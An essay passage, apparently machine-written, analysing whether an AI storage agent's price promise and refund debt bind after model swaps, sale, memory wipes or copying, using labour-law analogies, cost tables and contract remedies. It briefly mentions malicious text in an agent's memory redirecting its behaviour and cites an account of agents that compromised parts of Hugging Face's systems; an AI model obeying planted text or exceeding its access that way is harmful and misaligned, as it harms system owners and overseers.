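The importer keeps its claims against the warehouse company. It can demand the $3,000 and, if the company no longer supplies the spaces, the $19,500 cost of storing the toys elsewhere.

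It makes sense for the rival to owe less than the firm that bought the whole deployment, because the rival received less. But the importer would hardly notice the difference. In both cases, a firm it doesn't know sends it an invoice for $15 a space, written by an agent that has no record of the promise.

| Change | New operator? | Same agent? | By analogy with *Burns* | By analogy with *Golden State* | By analogy with the directive |
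|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | No | Probably, but nothing depends on it | Not needed, as $12 still binds | Not needed, as the company still owes $3,000 | Not needed |
| Sale and memory wipe | Yes | Yes at the sale, doubtful afterward | Must negotiate, but can ask for $15 | Owes $3,000 if it knew | Takes over the $12 price and the $3,000 |
| Two copies | Yes, two | Both copies qualify equally | The firm with the importer's account must negotiate | Either firm owes $3,000 if it knew, payable once | The firm with the account takes over the price and the debt |
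| Customer list only | Yes | No | Nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing |

### What the difference costs

At $12, the importer pays $6,000 a week, or $78,000 for the thirteen weeks. At $15, it pays $97,500. The importer pays $19,500 more if the new firm inherits only a duty to renegotiate and insists on the market price.

| What binds the new firm | Storage for 13 weeks | Refund | Net cost to the importer |
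|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The price and the debt, as under the directive | $78,000 | $3,000 | $75,000 |
| A duty to negotiate and the debt, as under *Burns* and *Golden State* | $97,500 | $3,000 | $94,500 |
| A duty to negotiate only, as under *Burns* | $97,500 | $0 | $97,500 |
| Nothing | $97,500 | $0 | $97,500 |

The last two rows are the same because a right to negotiate does little for a customer in an ordinary market. A union needs the duty to bargain because the employer might otherwise ignore the union. A storage firm already wants to talk to an importer with 500 pallets, and if the talks fail, the importer can pay $15 elsewhere. The duty would matter more if the town had only one warehouse.

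If the market price had instead fallen to $10, the importer would have done better under an approach like *Burns*, which would have freed it from its old bargain and saved it $13,000. An approach like the directive would have held the importer to $12 unless it had a right to refuse the new operator.

### Wiping the memory to escape

If memory is part of what makes an agent the same, an operator that wants to escape a promise has a reason to delete the agent's memory. It could also retrain the model to escape the promise. Under *Süzen*, cleaning contractors had a similar reason not to hire the old cleaners, but they then had to find other people to do the work, whereas an operator can delete a memory in minutes.

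The best reply is to judge the agent as it was at the sale, regardless of what the new firm does later. The seller could still wipe the memory the day before, perhaps at the buyer's request. A court could then ask why the seller did it, as the English judges in *ADI v Willer* asked about contractors' hiring. But operators also delete data for good reasons, such as protecting privacy or removing malicious text. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) warns that such text can redirect an agent's behavior long after it enters the memory.

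The same paper argues that agents need ways to forget information without disrupting their current goals, even if that information has shaped their commitments. If the promise were recorded in a separate list of commitments, the new firm could delete every email from May and still keep the importer's price.

Storing a record where the operator can't reach it would also help. Consumer Finance Monitor lists proving what an agent agreed to among the problems courts will face. One answer is the Legal Context Protocol, which records the terms a merchant offered and those an agent accepted, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept*. Such a record would prove the $12 price after a wipe, but not that the new firm has to honor it.

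### A judgment that comes too late

Jozef Spijkers was still waiting for an answer four years after the slaughterhouse changed hands. The importer has thirteen weeks, and on the first Monday it must decide where to send its trucks. If its own purchasing agent decides, the choice may take less than a second. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the law must be able to identify the legal person behind every act of an AI agent, that person's authority and who is liable for any loss, as fast as the agent acts. It finds that neither existing technical protocols nor legal processes can do this.

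Defenders of an identity test can reply that most people follow legal rules without going to court. If earlier judgments had made the answer clear, the new firm would expect to lose and so would charge $12. But a test with seven unweighted factors rarely makes the answer clear in a disputed case, and few businesses would pay lawyers for years to recover $19,500.

A presumption would work better. Under *Fall River*, an inherited union keeps its position until someone shows that it has lost its majority. A similar rule could require the buyer of a running agent to honor the agent's recorded promises until the buyer proved that they were not binding. The importer could then send its trucks on Monday. However, some firms would lose $1,500 a week on promises that turned out not to bind them, and might struggle to recover the money. If the firm refused to comply, the importer would still need a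 court or money held by a third party.

### When an update has to break a promise

Some promises are dangerous to keep. Suppose the agent made room for the importer's pallets by agreeing to stack them in front of a fire exit. The company needs to update the agent at once so that it doesn't keep that promise. A rule that made every updated agent carry out its earlier commitments would hinder this. Dickinson Wright's account of OpenAI agents that compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems shows that the need for quick changes is real.

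Separating what the company owes from what its agent does solves most of this problem. The company can have the agent refuse to block the exit, and the company can then offer the importer other space or pay for its losses. *Identity Is More Than Recall* allows for this at the technical level. It describes an agent's identity as also including rules for changing the agent's commitments, so an authorized update can produce a new version of them but an untrusted request can't.

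An operator might also be tempted to call an expensive promise unsafe, but it gains little by doing so if it has to pay compensation either way. A complete exemption for safety updates would be much easier to abuse, because the importer can't see why the company retrained its model.

### Too many debtors

Two copies are manageable, but an operator could license its agent to a hundred firms, and each copy might contain the importer's promise. If all hundred firms were liable, ninety-nine of them could owe a debt to a customer they had never served. Each firm would also have to check a long list of old promises before buying a cheap piece of software. Making the promise follow the customer's account avoids this in most cases, because the other firms would be liable only if they had agreed to be, or if the operator had used the copies to hide from its creditors.

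*How to Count AIs* proposes a more ambitious solution, a legal entity called an "A-corp" that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property and make contracts in its own name, and each of its acts would need a unique digital certificate. If an A-corp had promised the 500 spaces, it would owe them no matter which model it used or how many copies of its software existed. Copying the software would not create a second debtor, and selling the A-corp would be like selling a company's shares.

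No such entity exists yet. The Law Commission of England and Wales published a discussion paper on AI on July 31, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law Commission published discussion paper on Artificial Intelligence and the Law*. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the paper raised legal personality as a possibility. Even an A-corp would not end the problem, because its owners could sell its agent and customers and leave the debts in the empty entity. The importer would then face the same question about the A-corp's successor.

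### Express promises, notice and deposits

The importer could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking for better terms in May. The simplest is an express promise by the warehouse company to honor the $12 price whichever system it uses, and not to sell the storage business unless the buyer agrees in writing to do the same. The clause adds little when only the model changes, but it matters in the second and third changes because a buyer that signs becomes liable without any inquiry into identity.

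The clause can't bind a buyer that never signs it. If the warehouse company sells anyway, the importer can sue it for breaking the clause, but will recover nothing if the company has no money left. But a prudent buyer would ask to see the seller's contracts, and could lower its offer by $19,500 because of the importer's contract alone.

*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides wording that parties could adapt. This working draft for the European Law Institute, which has not adopted it, lets two businesses agree on the "eligible" systems each may use. They can list particular systems, set technical or functional requirements, or allow any suitable system. The draft offers three consequences if one side uses an ineligible system. The system's actions can fall outside the contract, using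 it can be a breach, or that side can be responsible for its actions and have to compensate the other for any loss.

If the contract lists the old model by name and excludes ineligible systems, then when the warehouse company changes models, the importer might have a delivery confirmation that the contract doesn't cover. It is safer to use functional requirements together with the third consequence, under which the company can also give up the right to disown an unexpected outcome. The draft's terms on attribution bind only the two parties, so they don't apply to a new operator either.

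Another option is to give customers notice of updates and a right to withdraw. This would do little to protect the importer's price, since leaving a $12 contract when the market price is $15 would cost it the same $19,500. It would be useful if the importer cared more about reliability, because the importer could test the new model before trusting it with the Christmas stock. The right to withdraw would also help a customer paying more than the market price.

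The parties would have to agree on what counts as an update, especially for agents that keep learning while in use, which are the kind *Governable Individuals* (2026) deals with. Notice of every small change would be useless, so the contract could require notice of a new model, a new operator or the deletion of stored commitments. It could also allow the company to give notice of an urgent safety update afterward.

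A deposit is the only one of the three that would pay the importer even if the warehouse company became insolvent. A deposit of $22,500 with a third party would cover the overcharge and a $3 price rise for thirteen weeks. The third party could return $3,000 when the company paid the refund, then $1,500 after each week in which the importer got its spaces at $12. Tying up the full amount for a quarter at 8 percent a year would cost the company about $450, and the gradual release would reduce that.

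The deposit would protect the importer in all four changes if payment depended only on whether the importer got its spaces at $12. But if the market price rose to $18, the importer would lose $39,000 over thirteen weeks, twice the amount in the deposit meant to cover a price rise. The company would also be unlikely to agree to a deposit for every small customer, so a deposit suits a contract of this size better than one for a single pallet for a weekend.
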